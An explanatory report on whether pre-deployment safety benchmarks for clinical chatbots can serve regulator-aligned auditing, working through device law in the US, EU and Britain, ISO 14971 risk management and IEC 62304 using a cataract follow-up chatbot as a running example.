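# Can pre-deployment safety benchmarks for clinical chatbots support regulator-aligned auditing of medical AI?

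## The question, the terms and the argument to be tested

A clinical chatbot uses a large language model to talk with patients or clinicians about health. Developers have used such chatbots to take medical histories, check on people after operations and follow long-term illnesses. A patient can say anything to a chatbot, so developers and researchers can't test every conversation before release and use safety benchmarks instead. A safety benchmark is a reusable set of dangerous situations. Typically, a second language model plays the patient (the simulated patient) and a third decides whether the chatbot behaved safely (the automated judge). The result is a pass rate, the share of test conversations that the judge counts as safe.

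Some of the people who build these benchmarks want regulators to use them too. Lim, He and colleagues (2025) promised "regulator-aligned safety auditing" in *MATRIX*, a benchmark from the University of York and Ufonia, a British maker of clinical voice assistants. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether many medical devices may be sold, published a discussion paper that outlines a role for benchmarks in that decision. Whether a benchmark result can support such a decision depends on what the result is supposed to show, and on the meaning of several terms that people in the field use loosely.

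### A patient who sees flashing lights

A cataract is a clouding of the eye's lens, which a surgeon treats by replacing the lens with an artificial one. Most patients recover without trouble, but the clinic still has to check on all of them. It asks largely the same questions each time, such as whether the eye is red or hurts, and a chatbot can ask these.

Suppose it does, and then reads back a summary in which the patient has had no problems since the operation. She hesitates, then says she has had some flashing lights and floaters (specks or threads that drift across the field of vision) but was too nervous to mention them earlier. Lim and colleagues print a very similar exchange, with a language model playing the patient. New flashes and floaters can be harmless, but they can also mean that the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, is detaching. Without prompt repair,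 a detached retina can cause permanent loss of sight in that eye.

Lim and colleagues expect the chatbot to recognise an emergency that belongs to this kind of follow-up and explain to the patient what to do about it. Their longer list of failures includes reassuring her falsely, ignoring the remark, guessing at a diagnosis, promising something the chatbot cannot do, and leaving her without instructions. It also includes telling her to call an ambulance, presumably because she needs an eye clinic quickly and a paramedic could do little for her.

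The terms needed here come from *Medical devices* (2019), the International Organization for Standardization's risk-management standard, known as ISO 14971. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. For the cataract patient, the harm is lost sight. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the chatbot's tendency to reassure patients who report a warning sign. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people to a hazard, such as a woman with a detaching retina reading that her symptoms are normal after surgery. A failed test conversation with a simulated patient can reveal a hazard, but it puts nobody in a hazardous situation and harms nobody.

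The standard defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be, as quoted by the Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical-device regulation. For our patient to go blind in one eye because of the chatbot, her retina has to start detaching, she has to notice the signs and mention them, the chatbot has to mishandle what she tells it, she has to act on its answer, and the delay has to make her lose sight that earlier treatment would have saved. A pass rate measures the chatbot's part in this sequence, but not how common detachment is among the clinic's patients or how many of them would ring the clinic anyway.

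The Johner Institute points out that a single injury usually unfolds as a chain of events, each of which meets the definition of harm and has its own probability. A torn retina, a detached retina and blindness in that eye would be three separate harms. In its view, most manufacturers skip this detail and so estimate their risks wrongly. ISO requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels.

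### Benchmark, study, audit, certificate, authorisation

The sources use "audit" in different senses. Lim and colleagues use it for work that an automated judge might take over. Ruani, in *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist*, describes her own scoring model with 36 "auditable benchmarks", meaning measures that someone could trace and check. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, quotes Chevon Rariy, a member of an FDA advisory committee, who thinks it unrealistic to ask tired clinicians to "audit every output", meaning to read it for mistakes. The table sets one meaning for each of five terms.

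| Term | Who does it | What it can conclude about the cataract chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Developers, academics or an outside tester | How often one version behaved acceptably in a fixed set of test conversations, and how rivals did on the same set |
| Clinical study | Researchers and clinicians, with real patients | What happened when these patients used it in these clinics |
| Audit | A party independent of the developer | Whether the evidence about it holds together, is traceable and meets stated criteria |
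| Certification | A body with recognised authority to attest conformity | That it met a named standard when the body examined it |
| Authorisation | A regulator, acting under law | That the maker may sell it for the use the maker has stated |

A benchmark is a test whose material and scoring method are set in advance. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025), written at the FDA's device centre, defines benchmarking as evaluation "on established testing datasets with predetermined metrics". According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA's discussion paper uses the term similarly, to mean published, reusable tests that measure performance at a particular point in time. The agency would also consider tests that a manufacturer writes for its own product.

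An audit checks existing evidence and does not produce new facts about patients. An auditor of the cataract chatbot would ask for the transcripts, the judge's reasons, the model version and the pass criteria, and check them against one another. If the maker had tested only cheerful, articulate patients, a competent auditor could report that gap, but the audit would not supply the missing test results.

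Certification goes further than an audit because the certifying body issues a verdict in its own name and can usually withdraw it. Craven reports a proposal by Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard, who raise the possibility of a public-private national review board that could certify and decertify clinical AI tools. The board's certificate would give a tool access to the market only if the law gave it that effect.

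Authorisation is the legal decision itself, and it applies to one product with one stated use. In December 2025 the FDA cleared an UpDoc product through the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's commentary, describes the product as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, supervised by a clinician. That clearance would not extend to a cataract chatbot built on the same language model.

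Authorisation does not always require a clinical study, though people outside the field often assume it does. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers at the firm DLA Piper, cites an analysis of roughly 1,000 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared. Most of the devices that public companies later recalled had not been clinically tested, and many of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The paper also cites a 2025 summit report from the medical journal *JAMA*, according to which a manufacturer can obtain clearance without showing that patients do better. Benchmarks that counted towards authorisation would therefore be added to a system that already clears some devices without clinical trials.

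### Exam questions and hazards

The best-known medical benchmarks are examinations. MedQA, which Garcia and colleagues give as the prominent example, consists of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam, so its starting point is what a doctor ought to know. Designing a hazard-based benchmark starts with the ways a particular system could hurt someone and works back to conversations that might provoke those harms. An exam question on our case would list flashes and floaters after cataract surgery and ask the model to choose the right diagnosis from several. In a hazard-based test, the patient mentions the symptoms as an embarrassed aside after the chatbot has already summed up, and the judge looks at what the chatbot does next. A model might pick the right diagnosis every time on the exam but still thank the patient and end the call in the hazard-based test.

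There is some evidence that models can do well on medical exam questions but less well on clinical tasks. Garcia and colleagues cite work by Yao and others, who tested models in the format of medical students' practical exams and found that those with good MedQA scores struggled with the more complex clinical tasks. Ruani describes a man who asked ChatGPT for a substitute for sodium chloride, took the sodium bromide it suggested, and ended up in hospital with bromide poisoning. When his clinicians repeated the query, the chatbot suggested bromide again without a warning. One case can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates a kind of failure that a multiple-choice exam can't detect, because the danger came from a warning the chatbot left out. From here on, "benchmark" means the hazard-based kind unless the text says otherwise.

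### Six premises

Supporters rarely lay out the whole argument for using these results in regulation and audit. The argument needs six premises, and the cataract chatbot illustrates each one.

1. *The rules let evidence of this kind count.* Device law and safety standards leave room for results from artificial conversations. The maker can put the benchmark report in its file, and a reviewer may give it weight.
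2. *The scenarios cover the hazards that matter.* Flashes and floaters are in the set, and so is every other serious way in which this chatbot could fail a person recovering from eye surgery.
3. *Simulated patients bring out the behaviour that real ones would.* If the chatbot goes wrong when a frightened seventy-year-old plays down her symptoms, it also goes wrong when a language model plays her.
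4. *The judge and the sample yield a trustworthy failure rate.* The automated judge recognises a bad answer, doesn't invent bad ones, and sees enough conversations for the resulting figure to mean something.
5. *That rate predicts safety in use.* A chatbot that fails less often in the test leads to less lost sight among the patients who talk to it.
6. *An outsider can rely on the result for the system in service.* The maker tested the deployed configuration (the complete product, with its model version, prompts, guardrails and interface), that product is still the one patients are using, and someone other than the maker can verify both facts.

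Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. Even a perfect judge cannot catch errors about the retina if no scenario covers it. An auditor also learns little from good scenarios if the vendor has replaced the product's underlying model since the test.

### A strong claim and a weak one

How strong the premises must be depends on which of two conclusions they are meant to support. The strong conclusion is that passing a benchmark suffices for approval, so a regulator needs no evidence from patients before the cataract chatbot goes on sale. The weak one is that the score is admissible evidence, which a regulator or auditor may weigh along with other evidence.

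The strong claim requires all six premises to hold fully. The weak claim requires that the rules admit the evidence and that an outsider can check it, but the other premises can be much weaker. If the scenarios cover only half of the serious hazards, for example, a pass is poor grounds for approval, but a failure on the retina scenario is still an excellent reason to send the product back. The weak claim can also hold if the pass rate predicts harm only roughly, as long as other evidence makes up for the imprecision.

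Hardly anyone asserts the strong claim outright, but Lim and colleagues come fairly close. They call their framework a blueprint for evaluation pipelines that "could underpin the safe certification and deployment of AI in healthcare". They say continuous real-world validation is essential, but they assign it to surveillance after the product is on the market. Read literally, that would leave simulated conversations as the main support for the decision to sell. But "could" is cautious, and they may not have meant to claim that much.

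Innolitics, a firm that prepares FDA submissions, leans the same way. It wants a lighter submission before sale in exchange for continuous monitoring afterwards, and argues that studies before sale can bankrupt a company while catching fewer of the failures that matter. Its clients would gain from this change. Even so, it approves of the FDA's idea of a clinical step between the benchmark and the market, which would be unnecessary if the strong claim were true.

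The FDA's position is close to the weak claim. In announcing its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA (2026) pairs benchmarking with "clinical confirmation" as the way to evaluate a device before it reaches patients. Clinical confirmation is its term for evidence that a device works with real patients or in clinically representative conditions. According to the paper, as quoted by Innolitics, benchmarking "may not fully establish" how a device will perform in real clinical use. The agency does not appear to intend a separate evidentiary standard for generative AI, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's position is still provisional. The agency has asked for comments on the paper, and a disclaimer on the paper's web page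 states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not communicate what evidence the agency expects in future submissions.

Some proposals would license clinical AI as states license doctors. Patel and Blumenthal would have a system sit certification examinations and then practise under expert supervision, as a resident does. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania argued for licensing in 2025. A table on the website of Penn LDI, the university's health-policy institute, lists "AI national board examinations" and then a supervised pilot in accredited centres as possible requirements. Penn LDI reports that Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter have since endorsed the approach, especially for systems that act without human supervision. All of these proposals give tests a formal role, but none treats passing one as enough to allow unrestricted use with patients.

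Tobey and colleagues are warier than any of them. They write that no settled benchmarks exist for good performance by a generative health product, and they advise companies against making bold claims based on unscientific benchmarks. They add that careful testing may already be a legal duty under the Federal Trade Commission Act and state AI laws, whatever the FDA decides. On that view, even the weak claim has to be justified separately for each benchmark.

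## When a health chatbot is a medical device and what its maker must then show

Premise 1 is that the rules allow results from artificial conversations as evidence. Device law sets evidence rules only for medical devices, and many chatbots that answer health questions are not medical devices. A maker therefore has to work out whether its chatbot is one before asking what evidence a regulator would accept.

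### The stated purpose decides

In European, American and British law, whether a product is a medical device depends mainly on its intended purpose, the use that the manufacturer states for it. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) explains the European law to chatbot designers using the example of a wooden stick, which is a food accessory in an ice lolly but a medical device if its manufacturer sells it for holding down a patient's tongue during an examination.

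In the US, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers products that a maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers similar purposes and adds others, such as monitoring and prediction. Great Britain applies its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which take their definition from an older EU directive. Regulators look for the purpose in the label, instructions and advertising, and can also consider what the product does. According to Marsfeldt and colleagues, occasional answers that go beyond the stated purpose do not change a chatbot's status, but a regulator may reassess a product that keeps giving them. The product's name matters less, so an "AI doctor" may legally be a health educator if it gives only general information, while an assistant with a modest name may be acting as a clinician if it judges a patient's symptoms.

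The makers of general-purpose chatbots offer them for almost any task and warn users not to rely on them for medical advice, which usually keeps the chatbots outside device law. FDA explained in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for its digital-health advisers, that developers do not generally intend foundation models (the general-purpose language models underneath chatbots) as devices. Another company can adapt the same model into an application that is a medical device. If our cataract patient describes her flashing lights to ChatGPT, she is using a product that no device regulator has reviewed, but if she describes them to her clinic's follow-up chatbot, she is probably using a medical device, even if both products run on the same model and give her the same answer.

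One reason for this rule is that the maker of a general tool can't prepare clinical evidence for every use people find for it, but chatbot makers can expect health questions. The trade publication MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who use language models reported using one for mental health. It also quotes Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, who sees commercial chatbots as one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health.

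A chatbot built specifically for health questions is more likely than ChatGPT to count as a medical device, because it invites people to describe their own condition. Marsfeldt and colleagues conclude that such a chatbot can become a device if it tailors its advice to what people tell it, even if its maker only meant to provide general information. They also cite a count of 1,055 customised health chatbots available in September 2024. None had approval from the European, American or Australian authorities, although 59% presented themselves as some kind of medical expert.

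### The American exclusions

Congress narrowed the US definition in 2016 by excluding some clinical decision support (software that helps with decisions about a patient's care). *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, lists four criteria for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline. Its recommendations must go to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for them independently and not rely primarily on the software.

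The exclusion requires the user to be a health professional, so it does not cover chatbots that advise patients. The FDA confirmed this when it revised its guidance in January 2026, stating on the page for *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that its device policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. If the cataract software read the transcript and suggested to a nurse, with reasons, that the patient may have a detaching retina, it might fall outside device law. It would not qualify for the exclusion if it gave the same suggestion to the patient.

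The January revision helps doctor-facing products most. Previously, the FDA counted it against a product to offer one recommendation where a list of options was possible. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the agency will now use enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, meaning it will choose not to apply device requirements to a product that may legally be a device. The statute has not changed, and the agency can revise this policy again.

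A second exclusion covers general wellness software, which encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. It can cover a chatbot that suggests a regular bedtime but not one that treats insomnia. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that turns users' readings into personal wellness recommendations. The company told MedTech Dive that the feature needed no submission to the FDA. The agency loosened some limits in its wellness guidance in January 2026. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that the rules for software that counts as a device have not changed, and that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

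### How one safeguard changes the European class

The EU sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Rule 11 of the MDR usually determines the class of software. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default, but in Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in someone's health, and in Class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors bodily processes is generally in Class IIa, or Class IIb if an error in monitoring vital signs could put the patient in immediate danger. Other medical software is in Class I.

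Marsfeldt and colleagues apply these rules to a chatbot for people who have gone home after a stroke. One of its functions is to ask standard questions about recovery. If the answers go only into a registry used to study patients as a group, the chatbot is not a medical device, because it does not influence any individual patient's treatment. But one of the standard questionnaires asks about thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and the designers have to decide what happens when a patient says yes.

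The maker of a chatbot for stroke survivors could have it display a fixed message with a crisis line number, which generally leaves it outside device law. If the chatbot automatically alerts a clinician, it becomes a device, probably in Class IIb. If it tries to counsel the patient through the crisis itself, it may be in Class III. Leaving out the question about suicide could amount to negligence, since stroke survivors are at raised risk and the maker would be ignoring a foreseeable danger.

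This is a careful legal reading that no authority has tested. Two interface researchers made the first assessment, and four legal scholars reviewed it over three rounds until the group agreed. Marsfeldt and colleagues acknowledge that regulators and assessors may reach different conclusions.

By the same reasoning, the maker of a cataract chatbot should assume that the MDR applies, because the clinic gives the product to a specific group of patients as part of their care. If the chatbot only records answers and passes them to a nurse, it is probably in Class I. If it tells a patient that her flashes need an urgent examination, it is judging her symptoms and belongs in Class IIa at least. An assessor could even argue for Class III, because blindness from a detached retina is irreversible. Including that advice gives the maker more to prove, but a chatbot that omits it to stay in a low class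 will fail Lim and colleagues' benchmark.

### Evidence before sale

| Route | What the maker must show | Who checks before sale |
|---|---|---|
| US 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a device already lawfully on the market | FDA |
| US De Novo | For a new type of device with low or moderate risk, that regulatory controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | FDA |
| US premarket approval | For the highest-risk devices, reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical trials | FDA |
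| EU Class I | Conformity with the MDR's safety and performance requirements, including a clinical evaluation | Usually only the maker |
| EU Classes IIa to III | The same, in greater depth as the class rises | A notified body |
| GB Class I | Conformity with the older directive's essential requirements, including a clinical evaluation | Usually only the maker |
| GB Classes IIa to III | The same, in greater depth as the class rises | A UK approved body |

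Under the 510(k) route, the new product must have the same intended use as an older one, called the predicate. Its technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the maker's data, which need not be clinical, show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate. A chatbot with no suitable predicate would need the De Novo route if its risk is low or moderate. A successful De Novo request creates a new device type, and later products can use the first one as their predicate. The first company therefore has a harder task than later ones, and the evidence the FDA accepts from it will shape their submissions.

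On 7 January 2026, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. The guidance called for evidence that the software's output relates to the medical condition, that the software processes its input correctly, and that its output is useful in the intended patients. The withdrawal did not change the legal standards for clearance or approval, but makers lost an official account of how to meet them.

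European guidance still makes the same three-part distinction. A hazard-based benchmark mostly tests the second part, whether the software turns input into the right output, and provides little evidence of benefit to patients. Except for Class III devices and implants, the MDR allows a maker to rely on non-clinical tests alone if it can justify why clinical data would not be appropriate. A chatbot maker could try that argument, but it would be hard to sustain for a product whose safety depends on how people talk to it when they are frightened or forgetful.

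Marsfeldt and colleagues' summary table lists clinical evidence and a quality management system (the company's documented procedures for design, testing and complaints) only from Class IIa upwards. But the MDR requires both from every manufacturer, although a Class I maker can often rely on published literature for the clinical evidence. From Class IIa upwards, a notified body must check both. Notified bodies are organisations, many of them private companies, that national authorities designate to assess devices. They examine the technical file, audit the quality system, and return at least once a year after certification. These visits are closer to an audit, as defined earlier, than anything in the US clearance process, though the manufacturer pays for them.

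Great Britain's rules, as last amended in June 2025, are looser for software than the EU's. They keep the older directive's classification scheme, which has no equivalent of Rule 11, so much software that would be in Class IIa in the EU is in Class I in Britain. Its makers declare conformity themselves and register with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). A company could therefore sell the cataract chatbot in Britain on its own declaration while a notified body in the EU was still reviewing it. Makers of Class I software still need a clinical evaluation, though as in the EU they may rely on non-clinical tests alone if they can justify it. In 2022 the government announced plans to move more software into higher classes. Britain also accepts devices with the EU's CE mark, under arrangements originally written as temporary, and EU device law continues to apply in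 Northern Ireland.

### Duties after sale

In all three places, the maker still has duties once the product is on sale. In its clearance letters, the FDA reminds US companies to register, report adverse events, label the product truthfully and run a quality system that investigates and corrects faults. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury. In the EU, they must collect and analyse experience with the device under a written plan, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner if someone has died. Britain has had similar rules since June 2025.

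These duties work best when a device's failure is easy to see. If a chatbot reassures a patient with a detaching retina and she loses her sight, someone has to connect the loss with a conversation weeks earlier before anyone can report it. None of the three systems specifically requires a maker to repeat a set of simulated conversations on a schedule.

### The AI Act has not yet taken effect for devices

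The EU's AI Act classes medical AI as high-risk if a notified body must assess it, which in practice means Class IIa and above. Makers of these products will also have to meet the Act's rules on risk management, documentation, logging, accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight, and notified bodies will assess the products under the Act and the medical device rules together. Under the Act, a Class I chatbot generally only has to tell users that they are talking to an AI.

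The high-risk duties do not yet apply to devices. They were due to start in August 2027, but the EU postponed them through a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, published on 24 July 2026 as Regulation 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The new date for most AI-enabled devices is 2 August 2028 (Arthur Cox, *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*). The amendments also let the European Commission limit AI Act requirements where device law already contains similar ones (SCL, *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*). Until the Commission uses that power, makers have to prepare for both sets of rules.

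Makers may never have to comply with the AI Act's version. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of device law that would take medical devices out of the Act's high-risk regime, as Medical Device Network reported. The revision was still not law in December 2026. The EU's member states agreed their negotiating position on 8 December, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the member states then have to agree on a text. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warned in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' version would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. Its members sell such checks, so it has an interest in keeping them, but the proposal would remove some of the outside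 scrutiny that an auditor could build on.

### What regulators have accepted

The clearest US case is UpDoc, the insulin app mentioned earlier. A clinician enters a plan for an adult with type 2 diabetes, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target glucose level and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, doses and symptoms by keypad, chat or voice. The software then calculates the next dose from the clinician's settings. The predicate in the clearance letter and summary (FDA 2025, K253281) is d-Nav, an insulin-dose calculator that patients operate by keypad. UpDoc's chat and voice interface is one of the main differences.

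UpDoc does not interpret symptoms. If a patient reports one that the clinician's plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Each dose adjustment can be at most 20% unless the clinician decides otherwise. That cap would reduce the harm if the software recorded "fifty" when the patient said "fifteen".

The FDA's documents never mention a language model. In June 2026, however, the company announced clearance for what it called the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* assumes that the announcement refers to the December clearance. It infers from a patent that the model follows an agenda, interprets what the patient says and puts the answers into fixed fields for the dose calculation.

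After UpDoc's announcement, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI-enabled device. In its 2024 paper, the agency reserved that term for devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality. If UpDoc's model only collects data for a calculator, the FDA may not count UpDoc as a generative AI-enabled device, so the company's claim and the department's statement could both be true.

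The summary lists software testing, cybersecurity testing and human factors testing, which checks whether people can use a product without dangerous mistakes. It also states that "no clinical testing was performed." According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, patients with type 2 diabetes and clinicians did take part in the human factors studies, and the agency found that they could perform the critical tasks safely. The FDA also refers to software tests across anticipated use scenarios. Those tests may have included scripted conversations, but neither document describes any or gives a figure for how often the app misunderstood a patient. A change plan that the FDA cleared with the product requires the dosing logic to stay deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose.

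In Europe the nearest counterpart is Prof. Valmed, which Marsfeldt and colleagues identify as the first chatbot with Class IIb certification for diagnostic and therapeutic decision support. It retrieves answers from a controlled database of documents, so its maker can trace an answer to its source. Marsfeldt and colleagues know of no purely generative chatbot that has been certified under the MDR. Outsiders can see at least an outline of what the FDA accepted from UpDoc, but EU law does not guarantee the same for Prof. Valmed. It requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and Class III devices, so the maker of a Class IIb chatbot can keep its clinical evidence largely private.

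### Premise 1 and the products outside the rules

For products that are medical devices, premise 1 holds in its weak form. None of the three jurisdictions bars a maker from submitting simulated conversations, and all three already accept non-clinical tests as part of the evidence. Sometimes no other evidence is needed. But UpDoc is a poor precedent for approving a chatbot on its benchmark score, because its most important decisions are set by a clinician's plan and a fixed calculation. The cataract chatbot would have to decide for itself whether an offhand remark about floaters indicated an emergency. Nothing in the UpDoc documents suggests that the FDA would clear such a product without evidence from patients.

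Premise 1 barely applies to products outside device law. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot can publish a benchmark result, but it has no device file to put it in, and no notified body or FDA reviewer will ask for it. Device law makes no one responsible for auditing the chatbot's medical answers, however many people rely on them.

Some US states have begun to regulate these products, mostly in mental health. California bars AI systems from implying that they hold a health-care licence. Another California law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, to publish it, and to send the state annual reports from July 2027. An earlier version of the bill would have required regular third-party audits, but legislators removed that provision. Illinois prohibits AI from providing therapy on its own, with fines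 of up to $10,000 per violation.

Utah comes closest to giving tests a legal role. Its 2025 law on mental-health chatbots offers companies a defence against some claims under the state's professional-licensing law if they file a written safety policy and follow it. The policy must provide for testing before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional. It must also provide for objective reviews of safety and accuracy, but these may be internal or external audits, so a company can qualify without letting an outsider see its results. Because the law covers only mental-health chatbots, it does not apply to one that answers questions about eye surgery.

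## What risk-management and clinical-safety standards require

Device law requires makers to control risk but leaves most of the method to technical standards. A company that wants a benchmark result to count as evidence therefore has to fit it into the documents these standards require. The main standard is ISO 14971, the source of the definitions of hazard, harm and risk given earlier. Regulators around the world recognise it, and most makers follow it. Companies that supply software to the NHS in England must also meet a clinical-safety standard, which requires a written argument that the product is safe.

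### ISO 14971 from plan to market

Van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* describes the risk-management process as six steps that apply to every medical device. Van Vroonhoven works at Philips and led the international working group responsible for the standard.

The process begins with a plan, which turns senior managers' policy on acceptable risk into criteria for one product. The policy takes account of regulations, other standards and the state of the art. Writing the criteria down at the start makes it harder for the team to adjust them later to suit its results. Many companies draw a chart of probability against severity and mark which combinations they will accept. Van Vroonhoven warns that a chart can't serve as the criteria on its own, because regulations and other standards may set specific limits. A minimum pass rate can't serve as the criteria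 on its own either, because it measures the share of conversations that pass rather than the number of injuries.

Risk assessment comes next. The team describes the intended use, including the condition, the patients and the setting, along with reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning uses that the maker does not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. For example, a patient might ask the cataract chatbot about her husband's chest pain. The team then identifies the hazards and the sequences of events by which each could put someone in a hazardous situation, both when the product works as designed and when it has a fault. It treats different hazardous situations and harms as separate risks. Van Vroonhoven adds that the worst outcome isn't necessarily the largest risk, since a milder harm may happen much more often. A chatbot does less harm by sending a healthy patient to hospital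 than by missing a detached retina, but it could make the first mistake every day.

The team estimates how probable and how severe each harm is and compares the result with the criteria in the plan. If the risk is unacceptable, the team has to add controls in a fixed order of preference. The best control is a design that removes the hazardous situation. For example, the cataract chatbot could hand every patient who mentions a new symptom to a nurse without commenting on the symptom. If that isn't possible, the team turns to protective measures, such as a separate program that looks for warning signs in the patient's messages and alerts the clinic. The last and weakest option is information for users, such as a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes.

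For each control, the maker has to verify both that the product contains it and that it works. A hazard-based benchmark is best suited to checking whether a control works. The maker then estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the control in place. If this is still too high and further reduction is impracticable, the maker may try to show that the benefits outweigh it. If it can't show this, it has to redesign the product, restrict its intended use (for example, by excluding patients who have already had a detached retina) or abandon the product. The maker also has to check that its controls have not created new risks. For example, a program that reacted to every mention of light would send people to urgent care who don't need it (over-escalation), and the resulting queue could delay care for someone who does.

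Many small risks can add up to a large one, so the maker next weighs all the residual risks together against the product's benefits. The plan must state the method for this in advance. The maker must tell users about any significant residual risks, and must review the whole process before the product goes on sale.

After that, the manufacturer must look for new information, including public information about similar products, and not just wait for complaints. It must reopen the risk file if it finds a new hazard, a risk turns out to be larger than estimated, or the state of the art has changed. The last condition could matter a great deal for chatbots. If a published benchmark showed that newer products miss far fewer warning signs, the maker of an older one would have to investigate whether its product's balance of benefit and risk was still acceptable.

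### Two probabilities

Van Vroonhoven describes an optional way of splitting the probability of harm, P. The first part, P1, is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs. The second, P2, is the probability that the situation then leads to harm, so that

P = P1 × P2

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinic uses the chatbot to follow up 10,000 cataract patients a year, and that 20 of them tell it about flashes or floaters caused by a detaching retina. If the chatbot wrongly reassures one in 20 of these patients, one patient a year ends up in the hazardous situation, and P1 is 1 in 10,000. If three in ten such patients lose sight that earlier treatment would have saved, P2 is 0.3. The probability of harm is then 3 in 100,000 for each patient the clinic follows up.

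A benchmark can estimate only the one-in-20 figure, which is one factor within P1. The rest of P1 depends on the clinic's patients, and P2 depends on what happens after the conversation, such as how soon a surgeon can operate. If detachments were three times as common, the risk would triple without any change in the pass rate.

Software specialists have long distrusted probability estimates of this kind. BSI's *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software* summarises the reasons given in IEC/TR 80002-1, a 2009 technical report on applying ISO 14971 to software. Software doesn't wear out, so it doesn't fail at random as a worn pump might. A coding error produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise, and it is very hard to estimate how often they will. The technical report therefore advises teams to concentrate on finding faults that could lead to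 hazardous situations, and to judge most of the resulting risks by severity alone.

If the maker of the cataract chatbot followed this advice literally, no test result could lower its estimate of the risk, because a better pass rate does not make blindness less severe. But the advice is much older than today's chatbots. A language model can give different answers to the same message, so a tester can repeat a conversation many times and measure how often the model fails. The resulting failure rate applies only to the conversations the tester chose. When makers cannot estimate a risk's probability, they can use the general guidance for such cases in ISO (2020).

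### The software and usability standards

IEC 62304, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers how a company plans, designs, tests, maintains and changes medical device software. Its current amendment (IEC, 2015) defines three software safety classes, separate from the legal classes of device. Software is Class A if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if controls outside the software keep the risk acceptable. Other software is Class B if it could cause only non-serious injury, and Class C if it could cause death or serious injury.

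The cataract chatbot would probably start in Class C, because permanent loss of sight is a serious injury. Its maker could argue for a lower class if a nurse promptly read every transcript, since health-care procedures count as controls outside the software. The standard requires makers to assume that the software will fail, but only when choosing the class, a limit that the Johner Institute says manufacturers tend to overlook. A maker that applied the assumption to its whole risk analysis would be treating the chatbot as if it wrongly reassured every patient, and would have no use for a pass rate.

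A foundation model bought from another company would probably count as "software of unknown provenance", the standard's term for ready-made components and for older ones without adequate development records. Under the amendment, a maker cannot claim this status for the complete device software. The maker must therefore account for the whole chatbot, even though it may know little about how the supplier trained the language model.

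IEC 62304 does not cover validation, the check that a finished product meets its users' needs in its intended use. A company can therefore follow the standard and still have no evidence that its chatbot is suitable for patients. A version written with language models in mind is unlikely to appear soon. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the working group had received just under 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft of a second edition, and that publication might not come until 2029.

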